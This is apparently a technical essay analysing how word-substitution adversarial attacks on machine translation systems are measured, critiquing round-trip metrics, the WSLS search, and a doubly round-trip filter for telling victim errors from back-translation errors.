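*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) examined four widely used ways of choosing substitute words and found that a large fraction of the substitutions were ungrammatical or changed the meaning. Filtering candidates by word or sentence embedding similarity did not reliably remove the bad ones. Even dictionary synonyms could be wrong, because the methods ignored which sense of the word the sentence used.

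The same thing happens in Zhang and colleagues' example of an *effective* attack, in which the victim model turned the chair of a convention into the head of China's NPC standing committee. They describe the change as synonym substitution, but the perturbed sentence also replaces high and new technology with the top leadership as what promoted the countries' development, and those are not synonyms.

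The victim model mistranslated the chair's title, but the attack had also changed the meaning of the source by switching from technology to leadership. The paper's ineffective example contains the same switch. The two examples in the table differ in whether the victim translated the new sentence correctly, which is all the criterion is meant to detect.

A high Mean Decrease (MD) does not show that harmless edits can easily fool a system, because some or all of the edits may have reversed the meaning. Neither MD nor MPD has an equivalent of the human ratings of meaning that Zou and colleagues collected.

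### The search and its results

Zhang and colleagues also built a black-box attack, Word Saliency speedup Local Search (WSLS), which looks for the substitutions that lower the reconstruction score most. It starts with a greedy search that tries every candidate at every position, translates each resulting sentence there and back, keeps the single replacement with the largest effect, and repeats this until it has replaced 20% of the words. It then tries to improve the result by restoring one of the original words and testing replacements elsewhere. Some of these moves restore a word at random, so that the search doesn't get stuck on a mediocre solution. Others save time by starting with words with high "saliency", meaning words that the masked language model predicts poorly from the rest of the sentence. The search stops when a full round of moves brings no improvement.

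They compared the full WSLS attack with three simpler ones. The first replaces words at random. The second picks positions at random but chooses the most damaging candidate at each. The third uses only the greedy first stage of WSLS.

The attacks targeted four translation systems. Two of them, a Transformer and an older recurrent network called RNNsearch, translated from Chinese to English. Zhang and colleagues attacked these two on six test sets from the US standards institute NIST, after removing sentences that were longer than 50 words or that online translators could not identify as the right language, which left 5,589 of 7,688 sentences. The other two were the winning English-to-German and English-to-Russian systems from the 2019 WMT competition, an annual contest for translation systems. Separately trained models translated the outputs back into the source language.

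These are the averages over the six Chinese-to-English test sets:

| Attack | Where it uses the score | MD, RNNsearch | MD, Transformer | MPD, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | Nowhere | 25.78 | 34.28 | 48.63% |
| Random positions, worst word | To choose words | 33.12 | 42.96 | 70.75% |
| Greedy stage only | To choose words and positions | 43.13 | 56.97 | 94.38% |
| WSLS | To choose both, then revise | 43.45 | 57.51 | 95.60% |

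The order was the same for German and Russian. For German, the MD was 26.47 for random replacement and 54.57 for WSLS, and for Russian it was 28.02 and 49.92.

Nearly all the gain comes from the greedy stage. On the 2002 test set, the local search raised the Transformer's MD from 65.34 to 66.03 and increased the running time from 2.87 to 8.23 minutes per sentence. At that rate, attacking the set's 617 sentences one after another takes about three and a half days.

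WSLS reduced round-trip BLEU by almost the same percentage for the Transformer and RNNsearch, 95.60% and 93.86%. The Transformer's larger MD therefore doesn't show that it is less robust. Its originals had a higher average round-trip BLEU, 62.12 against 47.34 for RNNsearch, so its score could fall by more points.

The 4.61 difference between 62.12 and 57.51 isn't quite the score of the Transformer's reconstructions after the attack, because the two numbers are different kinds of average. MD is an average of sentence scores, while BLEU for a test set normally pools its counts over all the sentences. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez describe this as the difference between an average of ratios and a ratio of averages.

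Suppose all 4 words match in one sentence and 8 of 16 match in another. The average share is 75%, but the pooled share is 12 out of 20, or 60%, because pooling gives long sentences more weight. Cavalin and colleagues found that averaging sentence scores brings BLEU and chrF much closer to human judgements than pooling does, so averaging is a good choice for MD. But it means that 62.12 isn't the exact starting score for the 57.51-point drop. That score may also include the sentences that Zhang and colleagues removed before the attack.

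### What a large decrease can mean

A loss of 95.60% sounds as if almost nothing came back. The BLEU formula allows a much milder reading.

If a 20-word sentence returns with only its twelfth word changed, its BLEU score is 86. Suppose an attack then replaces the 4th, 8th, 16th and 20th words, and none of the replacements returns unchanged, while the other words return as before. Fifteen of the 20 words still match, but the longest matching run is now three words, so BLEU without smoothing is zero and the percentage decrease is 100%. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they smoothed the scores, though their special rule suggests that exact zeros occurred.

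A search designed to lower BLEU favors changes spaced like this. A near-total loss of BLEU therefore doesn't show that the rest of the sentence was badly translated, or even that the four words were mistranslated, since a synonym breaks a run of matching words just as an error does.

A similar calculation provides a check on the figures for random replacement. If the attack changes 20% of the words at random and none of the changed words comes back after the round trip, a run of n words survives with probability of about 0.8ⁿ. BLEU takes the geometric mean over runs of one to four words, so it falls to about 0.8^2.5, or 57%, of its previous value, a loss of 43%. The reported losses are 43.17% for RNNsearch, 42.77% for German, 42.96% for Russian and 48.63% for the Chinese-to-English Transformer.

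Three of the four results are about what we would expect if the replaced words failed to return and the victim model translated the rest of the sentence as before. We don't need the popular idea of an adversarial example, in which one odd word ruins the whole translation, to explain them. This agreement is probably a little lucky, since some replaced words must have come back and some errors must have spread to other words.

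### Are the metrics accurate?

Zhang and colleagues claim in their abstract that their experiments show the metrics "could accurately evaluate the attack effectiveness", but it's hard to see how the experiments could have shown this.

WSLS tries many versions of a sentence and keeps the one with the largest decrease in reconstruction score. For a 20-word sentence with ten candidates per word, the greedy stage alone can try up to 740 versions (200 for the first replacement, then 190, 180 and 170 for the next three). Zhang and colleagues then rank the attacks by the average decrease in the same score. WSLS comes first, and random replacement, which doesn't use the score, comes last. The other two methods use the score more than random replacement but less than WSLS, and they rank in between.

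The search would have beaten random replacement on almost any score it was set to maximise. For example, if it had maximised the number of commas in the reconstruction, it would have produced more commas than random replacement.

The ranking does show that the search is effective at lowering the score, which wasn't guaranteed, because the greedy stage could have got stuck far from the best solution. It doesn't show how many more mistranslations WSLS causes. A decrease in the score comes partly from real damage to the victim model's translation and partly from measurement error, such as a mistake by the backward model or a harmless change of wording. A method that picks the largest decrease out of hundreds will tend to pick sentences where both are large. Some of the 23-point difference between random replacement and WSLS surely reflects real damage, but we can't say how much.

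Zhang and colleagues also treat the results as support for MPD in particular, because it shows a larger gap between WSLS and the greedy stage than MD does. On the Transformer, the gap is 1.22 points in MPD and 0.54 in MD. But a larger gap is a sign of accuracy only if we already know that WSLS is better by that much.

Random replacement is a weak baseline. Cheng, Tu and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Towards Robust Neural Machine Translation* to add noise to training data so that a system would learn to cope with small changes, not to find the most damaging change. Their formula favours replacements whose embeddings are close to that of the original word, but only slightly. The most similar word possible is only about seven times as likely to be chosen as the least similar. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, the ten nearest neighbours together get less than 0.3% of the probability.

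Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they followed the formula exactly. If they did, their baseline mostly inserted unrelated words, while WSLS was limited to close neighbours, so the two attacks differ in the kind of edit they make as well as in how they choose it.

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of circularity in ordinary translation. They call it metric interference, which occurs when the same metric, or a related one, both shapes a system's output and evaluates it. In one experiment, a model produced 20 candidate translations of each English sentence into Chinese, and the researchers used COMET, the trained metric mentioned earlier, to choose among them. Compared with the model's ordinary output, the COMET score rose from 87.22 to 88.38, while chrF fell from 43.23 to 39.75 and BLEU from 44.46 to 40.21. Because chrF and BLEU have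 plenty of faults, these drops alone don't prove COMET wrong, but the researchers found the same distortion when they compared COMET with human ratings of individual translations.

Evaluating with a different metric didn't fully solve the problem either. Selecting with BLEURT, another trained metric, also distorted the COMET scores of individual translations, though less strongly. This distortion probably occurs because the two metrics have similar designs and training data.

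These experiments selected for good translations rather than bad ones, so they don't directly measure the size of the effect for WSLS. The result for BLEU also differed, because choosing by BLEU lowered the BLEU score slightly, to 44.34. But that selection compared the candidates with one another and did not use the evaluation reference. WSLS has access to the score by which it will be ranked, which gives it a much more direct advantage.

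Testing the metrics requires comparing them with a judgement that the search did not influence. The obvious way is to ask bilingual readers whether y′ is a faithful translation of x′. Zhang and colleagues report no human evaluation. They try their sentences on Baidu's and Bing's translators, which the search had not attacked, but they score the results with the same backward model and BLEU comparison.

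Later work on related problems has been more careful. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains translation systems by rewarding them for good reconstructions. It warns that a system could earn the reward even if its forward translations are nonsense, so it scores those translations separately, against human references and for fluency. It can use references because nobody has altered the source sentences.

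An attack has no such references, but *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) offers a workable alternative. It trains models to rewrite texts to make them harder to translate, using automatic difficulty scores as the reward. It then evaluates each model under all four of its difficulty metrics, not just the one used to train that model. Training uses only English-to-Italian translations, while the human evaluation uses translations into German, so a rewrite that only exploits a quirk of the Italian scores should have little advantage in the human evaluation.

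## Does a bad round trip show a fault in the victim or in the backward model?

Either the victim or the backward model can cause a bad round trip. *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives a Chinese example. The attack replaced 巨大 ("huge") with 轻便 ("light", as in easy to carry). The victim translated the new sentence into English well, but the backward model translated that English badly. Since x̂′ was far from x′, the adversarial effect (how much worse x′ survives the round trip than x does) was large. The criterion of Zhang and colleagues would therefore wrongly attribute the backward model's error to the victim.

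An ambiguous word can easily cause a bad round trip even when the victim's translation is correct. In an invented example, the victim correctly translates 轻便设备 (portable equipment) as "light equipment", but a backward model could use the lamp sense of "light" and return 灯光设备 (lighting equipment).

Lai and colleagues distinguish three situations in which the round trip loses a lot:

| Victim's translation of x′ | Backward model's translation of y′ | Is x′ adversarial for the victim? |
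|---|---|---|
| Bad | Good | Yes |
| Bad | Bad | Yes |
| Good | Bad | No |

All three can produce the same reconstruction score, but only the last is a false alarm. When both translations are bad, the failures are often connected, because garbled English gives the backward model little usable information.

Even a blameless backward model wouldn't let us charge the whole loss to the victim, since BLEU also falls when only the wording changes.

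### A backward model fine-tuned on the test sentences

Zhang and colleagues tried to solve the problem by making the backward model, which they call an "oracle", so good that few of the errors could come from it. For Chinese, they trained a Transformer on a standard English-Chinese collection, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the NIST test sets, which also contained the sentences they attacked. It then averaged 82.94 BLEU from English to Chinese, ranging from 79.14 to 88.63 across the six sets. The two victims, translating from Chinese to English, averaged 36.71 and 41.55.

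A score of 83 on sentences from the model's training data mostly shows that the model learned those sentences, and doesn't measure how well it translates the English version of a sentence that an attacker has just made up.

The backward model was fine-tuned on English references paired with the original Chinese sentences, which probably inflates the measured effect of an attack. This is an inference from how the model was trained, not an experimental result. When the victim translates an original x, its output resembles the reference, so the backward model tends to return x word for word, which raises sim(x, x̂). The perturbed x′ wasn't in the fine-tuning data, so sim(x′, x̂′) isn't raised in the same way. It may even fall, because y′ still shares most of its words with the reference for x, and the backward model may return parts of x even where y′ differs from that reference. Whether or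 not sim(x′, x̂′) falls, the measured adversarial effect grows, however well the victim translated x′.

Suppose x scores 45 and x′ scores 30 with a backward model trained on neither sentence. The decrease is 15 points, or 33%. If memorised wording raises the score for x to 60 and x′ stays at 30, the decrease is 30 points, or 50%, even though the victim is the same.

There is good evidence that fine-tuned back-translators restore familiar sentences. In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on one manufacturer's farm machinery manuals so that it could translate other manuals back into English for an English-speaking checker. Oksanen then planted errors in the foreign-language versions, such as a changed number or a "must" weakened to "should". Many errors that were visible in the untuned model's translations, most of all the weakened obligations, were no longer visible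 after fine-tuning, while translation-quality scores rose. In the two test manuals, 69% and 42% of the text units also appeared word for word in the training manuals.

When the backward model restores a familiar English sentence, it hides an error in Oksanen's test, because Oksanen compares the back-translation with that same sentence. Zhang and colleagues compare it with the unfamiliar x′ instead, so restoring the familiar x makes a faithful translation look wrong.

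The German and Russian experiments suggest that the inflation doesn't account for most of the effect. In these experiments, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the backward models on test sets from previous years' competitions and attacked the 2019 sets. WSLS still removed 92.22% and 92.48% of the reconstruction score, only slightly less than for the two Chinese-to-English victims.

Those figures are too close to 100% to show much difference. Random replacement is a better comparison because it leaves more than half the score intact. Its losses were about 43% for every victim except the Chinese-to-English Transformer, which lost 49%. If memorisation mattered much, both Chinese-to-English victims should stand out, but only one does. This is a rough check because the languages and victims also differ, but it makes a bias of a few percentage points more plausible than one that explains the whole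 result.

A direct test would be cheap. Translators would put a few hundred perturbed sentences into English, and the backward model would translate that English back. If the resulting BLEU is near 82.94, the suspicion is wrong.

Lai and colleagues report that false alarms remained despite the fine-tuning. But in one comparison, of several systems' round-trip scores on noisy text, they also fine-tuned their own backward model on the test set, so the same doubt applies to those scores.

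### The transfer test on Baidu and Bing

Zhang and colleagues also gave their perturbed sentences to two online translators that the search had never attacked. They had Baidu and Bing translate sentences from the 2002 NIST set into English, and then used their own fine-tuned model to bring the translations back. These are the reconstruction scores for attacks that the search had developed against the Transformer:

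| Sentences | Baidu | Bing |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 41.81 | 38.15 |
| Random positions, worst word | 19.64 | 17.13 |
| Greedy stage only | 16.89 | 14.82 |
| WSLS | 17.30 | 14.68 |

Baidu's scores range from 16.89 to 19.96 and Bing's from 14.68 to 17.59 when the attacks developed against RNNsearch are included. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of "high transferability", meaning that sentences that fool one system also fool others.

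Even if Baidu and Bing do badly on the same sentences as the Transformer, the fault may lie in the backward model rather than in the difficulty of the sentences, because only the forward system changed. A perturbed sentence that the backward model can't reproduce will score badly whichever system supplies the English, so the test can't show whether the forward or the backward translation failed. To find out, the researchers would have needed a different backward model, preferably one that had not been exposed to the NIST sets.

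On the same 2002 set, before the researchers removed long and noisy sentences, the unaltered sentences had round-trip BLEU scores of 70.90 through the Transformer and 55.46 through RNNsearch, but only 41.81 through Baidu. It would be surprising if a major commercial translator in 2021 were that much worse than a recurrent network trained on 1.25 million sentence pairs. A more likely explanation is that the Transformer, RNNsearch and the backward model were trained on the same kind of data, so the backward model works best on English that resembles their output. If so, the reconstruction score partly measures how well the backward model matches the victim.

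Other results in the test are evidence against attributing everything to the backward model. On the Transformer, WSLS lowered the score by about 18 points more than the method that picks positions at random, but on Baidu and Bing its advantage was only about 2.4 points. If WSLS had mainly found sentences x′ that the backward model couldn't produce from any translation, most of the advantage should have carried over, because the backward model was the same. Most of the advantage must therefore have depended on the Transformer's particular English translations. These may have been wrong, or correct but worded in a way that the backward model handled badly.

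Reading the English translation settles some cases. In one printed example, Baidu turned the chair of a convention into the "president of the National People's Congress", which is a mistranslation regardless of the back-translation. In the other, which is about outbreaks of disease, the perturbed Chinese sentence x′ states that "these patients" may cause thousands of deaths, but Bing's translation attributes the deaths to the outbreaks. This is a much weaker example of a failure, because Bing's version differs from x′ but is surely what a sensible writer would have meant.

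### A second round trip from the other side

Lai and colleagues try to identify the faulty system with a second round trip that starts in the target language, a method they call doubly round-trip translation. If y′ goes into the source language and back with little loss, the backward model presumably translated it well, so any large loss on the ordinary round trip must come from the victim.

The ordinary trip gives the relative loss

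d_src = [sim(x, x̂) − sim(x′, x̂′)] / sim(x, x̂)

which is the percentage decrease of Zhang and colleagues for one sentence, written as a fraction. The trip from the target side gives

d_tgt = [sim(ref, f(g(ref))) − sim(y′, f(g(y′)))] / sim(ref, f(g(ref)))

where ref is the original reference. The evaluator accepts x′ as adversarial if

d_src > β and d_tgt < γ

For English to German and English to French, the thresholds β and γ were both 0.5. The perturbed sentence had to lose more than half of the original's reconstruction score, and y′ had to keep more than half of the score that the human reference got on the same trip. For Chinese to English, γ was also 0.5 but β was 0.01, so any loss above 1% was enough.

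The reference only shows how well the backward model translates a good target-language sentence. Nobody compares it with y′, so it doesn't matter that it isn't an accurate translation of x′.

When both thresholds are 0.5, the grammatical version of the election example, in which "won" becomes "lost" and the Chinese doesn't change, passes, and a sentence about portable equipment fails. The scores are invented, except for the zeros and ones in the election column. Those assume that the Chinese is translated back into the "won" sentence and that the victim translates that sentence as before.

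| | "Won" becomes "lost" | "Huge" becomes "light" |
|---|---|---|
| sim(x, x̂) | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| sim(x′, x̂′) | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| **d_src** | **1.00** | **0.75** |
| sim(ref, f(g(ref))) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| sim(y′, f(g(y′))) | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| **d_tgt** | **−0.25** | **0.80** |
| Verdict | Accepted | Rejected |

Both sentences lose enough on the ordinary round trip to count as attacks. In the election example, the wrong Chinese sentence comes back unchanged after translation into English and back, so the evaluator correctly attributes the error to the victim. In the other example, the correct English sentence comes back as a different sentence, so the evaluator suspects the backward model and discards the example.

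### What the filter achieved

Lai and colleagues used the method to produce extra training data. For each training sentence, they replaced about 20% of the phrases, chose the positions that hurt the reconstruction most, and kept the result if it passed. The last column is the share of examples that passed the ordinary round-trip test but failed the new one:

| Direction | Training sentences | Passed on d_src | Passed on both | Removed by d_tgt |
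|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 1,252,977 | 1,236,485 | 956,308 | 22.7% |
| English to German | 5,859,951 | 2,670,044 | 2,336,285 | 12.5% |
| English to French | 2,037,962 | 1,639,661 | 1,466,756 | 10.5% |

They describe the French figure as about 10% of "fake adversarial examples", their term for what the filter is meant to remove. They do not report having bilingual readers check whether the victim had translated the removed sentences faithfully, so the true false-alarm rate could be higher or lower.

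Their first piece of evidence is that the examples that pass a stricter filter are harder for the victim to translate. On the 2006 NIST set, the victim's average BLEU was 11.2 with no limit on d_tgt and 8.0 with the strictest limit, γ = −10. A lower score is supposed to mean a more damaging attack.

However, BLEU needs a reference for x′, and no human had written one, so the researchers generated it with a masked language model. Where the attack had replaced a Chinese phrase, they blanked out the matching phrase in the human reference, and the model filled the gap using the perturbed Chinese sentence and the rest of the English one. This can work well, as when 拥护 ("support") became 反对 ("oppose") and the model changed "support" to "oppose" in the English. But when the model fills the gap wrongly, a faithful translation by the victim gets a low score. Without an error rate for these generated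 references, we can't say how much of a score of 8.0 or 11.2 reflects bad translation.

The strictest limit also selects unusual sentences. For d_tgt to be below −10, y′ must score more than eleven times as high as the human reference after the round trip. BLEU can't exceed 100, so the reference must score below about 9. The 8.0 therefore comes only from sentences whose human translation the two systems translated very poorly into Chinese and back. The victim would probably match such references poorly even without an attack. To separate the two explanations, we would need the victim's BLEU on the unaltered versions of the same sentences. Without it, the three-point difference is weak evidence that the filter finds real attacks.

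On an English-to-French test set with natural errors such as typos and bad grammar, a model trained without adversarial examples scored 35.02 BLEU. Adding the unfiltered examples raised the score to 35.73, and adding the filtered ones instead raised it to 36.36. The last two scores differ significantly, and all three are easier to trust because they are based on human reference translations. Lai and colleagues also tested five kinds of artificial noise in Chinese and German translation. The filtered examples gave a better average than the unfiltered ones in all ten combinations of noise and language, although in one the difference was 0.01.

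So the filter improves training data, though it is less clear that removing false alarms is the reason. A false alarm is a sentence that the victim already translates well, so training on it with a correct translation should do little harm. Yet in German, adding the unfiltered examples made the system worse than the untouched baseline on four of the five kinds of noise, which harmless examples wouldn't do.

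The filter may help by removing nonsense. If the substitutions have turned x′ into gibberish, the victim's output is likely to be garbled and fail the second trip. The masked language model is also likely to generate a bad reference for x′, which would harm training. Removing such pairs would therefore help regardless of which system caused the original loss. Comparing the filter with one that removes gibberish directly would test this explanation.

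### What the second trip gets wrong

The trip from y′ is less independent than it looks. Its first step, g(y′), is x̂′, which the evaluator already has from the ordinary round trip. The full chain is

x′ → y′ → x̂′ → f(x̂′)

and the only new step is the last one, another translation by the victim. The system under suspicion helps decide whether the other system is to blame.

The filter can reject real attacks, because a large d_tgt may come from the victim mistranslating x̂′ even when the backward model translated correctly. Lai and colleagues concede this and expect it to affect a small number of examples, but they give no count.

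The filter can also discard real attacks in a way that they don't discuss. When both systems fail, they classify x′ as a genuine adversarial example, but the filter will usually reject it because the backward translation of y′ is bad. In the example from Zou and colleagues quoted earlier, the victim plainly failed when it produced "eastern jerusalem explores a case of eastern europe". Yet a sentence this incoherent may well come back from a second trip as something different. Because the filter tends to discard the most garbled translations, it is a poor way to count a system's failures.

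The filter can also accept false alarms. Suppose again that the victim correctly translates 轻便设备 as "light equipment" and the backward model turns this into the Chinese for "lighting equipment". If the victim translates that phrase as "light equipment" too, y′ comes back unchanged. The loss on the ordinary trip is real and d_tgt is low, so the filter accepts the example as a successful attack even though the victim translated x′ correctly. If the victim had written "stage lamps" instead, y′ would have come back damaged and the filter might have rejected the example. The verdict can therefore depend on how the victim translates the backward model's mistake, a phrase that the attacker never wrote.

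A relative threshold also accepts some ordinary backward errors. If the human reference scores 0.30 after back-translation and y′ scores 0.16, d_tgt is 0.47 and the example passes. But 0.16 is a poor reconstruction, and we can conclude only that the backward model did badly on both sentences.

### Several backward systems, or a person

The problem would be smaller if the verdict didn't depend on one backward model. An evaluator could keep y and y′ fixed, send both through several independent backward systems g₁, g₂ and so on, and calculate the adversarial effect for each:

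Eⱼ = sim(x, gⱼ(y)) − sim(x′, gⱼ(y′))

If the victim mistranslated x′, most competent backward systems should show a large decrease. If only one shows it, that one is the likelier culprit. Here are two invented cases:

| | E₁ | E₂ | E₃ | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One backward system failed | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| The victim failed | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

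The median is safer than the mean, which one bad backward system can pull up. The panel shouldn't include the backward model that guided the attack search, because the search has already selected sentences on which that model gives large decreases.

The closest experiment tests whole translation systems rather than altered sentences. *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation* (Zhuo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) examines systems that copy source words into the output untranslated. Copied words can come back unchanged, so these systems get high round-trip scores for bad translations. The paper's remedy, X-Check, runs each forward system's output through the backward systems of all competitors and averages the results. When one copying system was compared with five that did not copy, X-Check identified it in all four language pairs, while the check without cross-pairing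 did so in one.

When none of the five systems was a copier, X-Check ranked them slightly less accurately than scoring without cross-pairing did. Its correlation with the correct scores was 0.52, against 0.58, although it did better with three or four competing systems. This supports using several backward systems when there is reason to distrust one pairing, but an average over a whole test set is much steadier than a judgment about one sentence.

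An older, less encouraging result comes from van Zaanen and Zwarts (2006), who concluded in *Unsupervised measurement of translation quality using multi-engine, bi-directional translation* that round trips couldn't measure a system's quality, even with several translation systems combined. Their systems predate neural translation, so the result is limited evidence about current ones.

The effect of the backward system also depends on the similarity score. In *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation*, Moon, Cho and Park (2020) scored 22 English-to-German systems using eight backward systems. Depending on the backward system, the scores' correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.509 to 0.845 with BLEU, but only from 0.908 to 0.948 with SBERT, which turns each sentence into a vector intended to represent its meaning.

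Four of the eight were the same model at different stages of training, which accounts for the lowest figures. The figures for the other four ranged from 0.776 to 0.845 for BLEU and from 0.940 to 0.948 for SBERT. So replacing BLEU with a score based on meaning should remove the apparent backward errors that are only differences in wording, but it won't help when the backward model gets the meaning wrong.

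The same experiment suggests that the best translator is not necessarily the best backward model for evaluation. Google's system had the highest BLEU, 46.96, but Microsoft's, with 42.68, gave round-trip BLEU scores that agreed better with human judgments (0.845 against 0.797). Moon and colleagues suspect that backward systems trained on the competition's own data sometimes repair faulty output. Their example is "Kim Jong Un", which a forward system shortens to "Kim" and the backward system expands again. A backward model with a high BLEU score may be good at restoring missing source content, but a round-trip test needs a model that translates only the text it is given.

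Independent systems can still make the same mistake. For example, "light equipment" is ambiguous, and systems trained on similar text may all translate it using the more common meaning.

Some evaluations don't need to separate the two directions. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) test each language model by having it translate English sentences into 29 languages and back. This is reasonable for a benchmark of the model's overall ability, since the same model makes the errors in both directions. But an attack on a particular source-to-target system has to be judged on that direction alone.

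A human back-translator would avoid most of these problems, provided they hadn't seen x or x′ and so couldn't restore either from memory. They could also flag "light" as ambiguous instead of choosing a meaning. But anyone who can reliably translate y′ back can also compare it directly with x′ and judge whether it is faithful, which is quicker. Human back-translation therefore makes sense mainly when the people making the final judgement read only the source language.

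A bilingual reader can check a random sample instead of every sentence. If the reader examines 200 randomly chosen examples flagged by the round trip and finds that the victim translated 20 of them faithfully, the estimated share of false alarms is 10%, give or take about four percentage points. A check of this size on the sentences removed by the filter of Lai and colleagues would show roughly how many of them were really fake.

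## Which errors can a round trip hide, and which can it invent?

Suppose x′ is "The dentist pulled out two of his teeth" and the victim model translates "teeth" into German as *Zehen* (toes) instead of *Zähne*. A backward model that relies on context may return "teeth" anyway, because dentists pull teeth. The reconstruction then matches x′ exactly, and the evaluator misses a serious mistranslation.

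Now suppose the attacker has changed "teeth" to "toes", and the victim translates the new sentence correctly. The German is the same as before, so the backward model returns "teeth" again. This time the reconstruction doesn't match x′, so the evaluator counts a correct translation as the victim's error.

Both cases are hypothetical. They have the same translation and reconstruction, but the first is a miss and the second is a false alarm. Word substitutions usually make a sentence less predictable, so a backward model that restores the expected word will probably cause more false alarms than misses in tests of such attacks.

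### Errors that disappear on the way back

A word that the victim leaves untranslated can return intact, as in the earlier test of copying systems. Bhandari and Chen (2023), in *Lost In Translation*, show a restaurant review in which an attack split "banana" and "week" into "ban ana" and "w eek". After a round trip through another language, both came back unchanged. The forward system had almost certainly copied "w eek" into the foreign text, where it means nothing. An evaluator could search y′ for source words, but would have to exempt names and numbers, which a translator should often copy.

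A word translated in the wrong sense can also return unchanged. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, gives the example of "tit for tat", which the online translator Babelfish turned into the Portuguese *melharuco para o tat*. *Melharuco* is the bird called a tit, and Babelfish left "tat" in English. Translating this meaningless phrase back into English still produced "tit for tat".

The backward system translated *melharuco* correctly, since "tit" is an English name for such a bird, so a better backward model wouldn't solve this problem. If a victim model translates the "bat" in "He swung the bat" into Chinese as 蝙蝠, the flying animal, even a professional translator who sees only the Chinese will write "bat".

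In other cases, both systems make a real error and the two cancel out. Suppose the victim translates "two billion euros" into German as *zwei Billionen Euro*, which means two trillion euros. If the backward model also confuses *Billionen* with "billion", it returns "two billion euros", and the round trip hides a thousandfold error.

The round trip also nearly hid an error in the review with the split words. The reviewer called the ice cream "a steal IMO", where IMO means "in my opinion", and the round trip returned "an OMI robbery". OMI is the French and Spanish abbreviation for the International Maritime Organization, which is abbreviated IMO in English. The forward system probably translated "IMO" as the agency's abbreviation, and the error is visible only because the backward system left "OMI" untranslated. A better backward system would have restored "IMO" and hidden the error.

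Somers also explains why very poor translations can come back close to the original. The systems of that time translated word for word when they couldn't analyse a sentence, and doing this in both directions tends to return the original words. In one example, the German for "made it clear" used the verb for cleaning, and the English came back with "has cleans made". Even so, 19 of the 32 words in the garbled reconstruction also occur in the original.

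Somers gives this reconstruction a BLEU score of 0.59, which is about the share of single words that match. The usual formula, which combines matches for runs of one to four words, gives only about 0.16. So BLEU can help catch word-for-word translation when the output comes back scrambled, but not when it comes back in the right order.

### Faults that a round trip invents

A round trip can raise a false alarm when the victim handles a difficult input well. Suppose the victim reads through the misspellings in *C'étiat en Jiullet 1969* and the sentence returns as *C'était en juillet 1969*. Only *en* and *1969* match x′, and they aren't next to each other, so unsmoothed BLEU is zero. Another victim that copies both misspelled words into its English output can score 100 if they return intact, even though it failed to translate them.

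This false alarm becomes more likely as systems get better at handling typos, a trend that Peters and Martins documented. Its likelihood also depends on the input language. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that the Qwen and OLMo models handled typos better when translating from English than into it. The difference was clearest for less-resourced languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Armenian and Georgian. The same low round-trip score is therefore more likely to be a false alarm for a misspelled English sentence than for a misspelled Georgian one.

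Desilets and Hermet (2009) used this cleaning effect deliberately, to correct the French of second-language learners. Round trips worked better on errors caused by the learner's first language than on other errors. For example, an English speaker might write *Je suis vingt ans* for "I am twenty". Translating this into English can easily produce "I am twenty", and translating that back gives the correct *J'ai vingt ans*. *Lost in Translationese?* (2023) cites Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard for evidence that round trips help with grammar correction under some conditions. But the cleaning is unreliable, as the "w eek" example shows.

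Round trips also paraphrase correctly spelled sentences, and Somers wouldn't expect even two human translators to return the exact wording. In one of his examples, "The spirit is willing but the flesh is weak" was translated into Russian and came back as "The spirit wishes, but the flesh is weak." Somers considered this an understandable paraphrase and the Russian a reasonable translation. The returned sentence has a BLEU score of 52 against the original, ignoring punctuation and capital letters.

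*Corpora Generation for Grammatical Error Correction* (2019) used round trips through a competitive translation system to make training data. Only a small fraction of the resulting sentence pairs were identical, compared with real collections of corrected sentences. The round trips didn't produce some common human mistakes, such as confusing "your" with "you're", so the researchers had to add these separately. If an attacker's sentence contains such a mistake, the backward model is unlikely to reproduce it, even when the victim model has translated the sentence correctly.

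Zhang and colleagues subtract the score of x′ from the score of x, which cancels the points lost to harmless paraphrasing only if both sentences lose about the same number. In an invented example, "He bought a car" returns unchanged from the round trip. The attacker changes it to "He bought an automobile", the victim model uses the correct German word, *Auto*, and the backward model again returns "He bought a car". Unsmoothed BLEU falls from 100 to 0, although both models translated correctly.

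### Differences that the target language does not mark

Cao, Li and colleagues (2020), in *SemMT*, used Google Translate to send 500 English sentences into Chinese and back. They counted 265 mistranslations, 148 of which confused singular and plural. Most Chinese nouns have the same form for both, so the system often had to choose one when translating back into English. Of the remaining errors, 87 occurred in the forward translation and 30 in the backward translation.

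An evaluator who blamed the forward translation for all 265 would have been right about only a third of them. This proportion may not hold for ordinary text, because the test sentences described text patterns, such as "lines with the string 'dog' before a vowel", and such descriptions are full of singular and plural nouns.

Tense causes a similar problem. Chinese verbs do not change form for tense, so 他在北京工作 can come back into English as "He works in Beijing" or "He worked in Beijing".

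A faithful translation can produce the largest possible adversarial effect when the source language marks gender and the target language does not. Suppose "The doctor said he was tired" goes into Turkish and returns unchanged. The attacker then changes "he" to "she". The normal Turkish translation, *Doktor yorgun olduğunu söyledi*, is the same for both sentences, so the backward model returns "he" again. Unsmoothed BLEU between the altered sentence and its round trip is zero, and the adversarial effect is 1. A Turkish reader doesn't learn that the doctor is a woman, but would not learn it from most human translations either.

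In the round trip, this looks the same as the case of "win" and "lost", but Chinese has ordinary words for winning and losing, while Turkish has no separate pronouns for "he" and "she". An evaluator needs to know something about the target language to tell the two cases apart.

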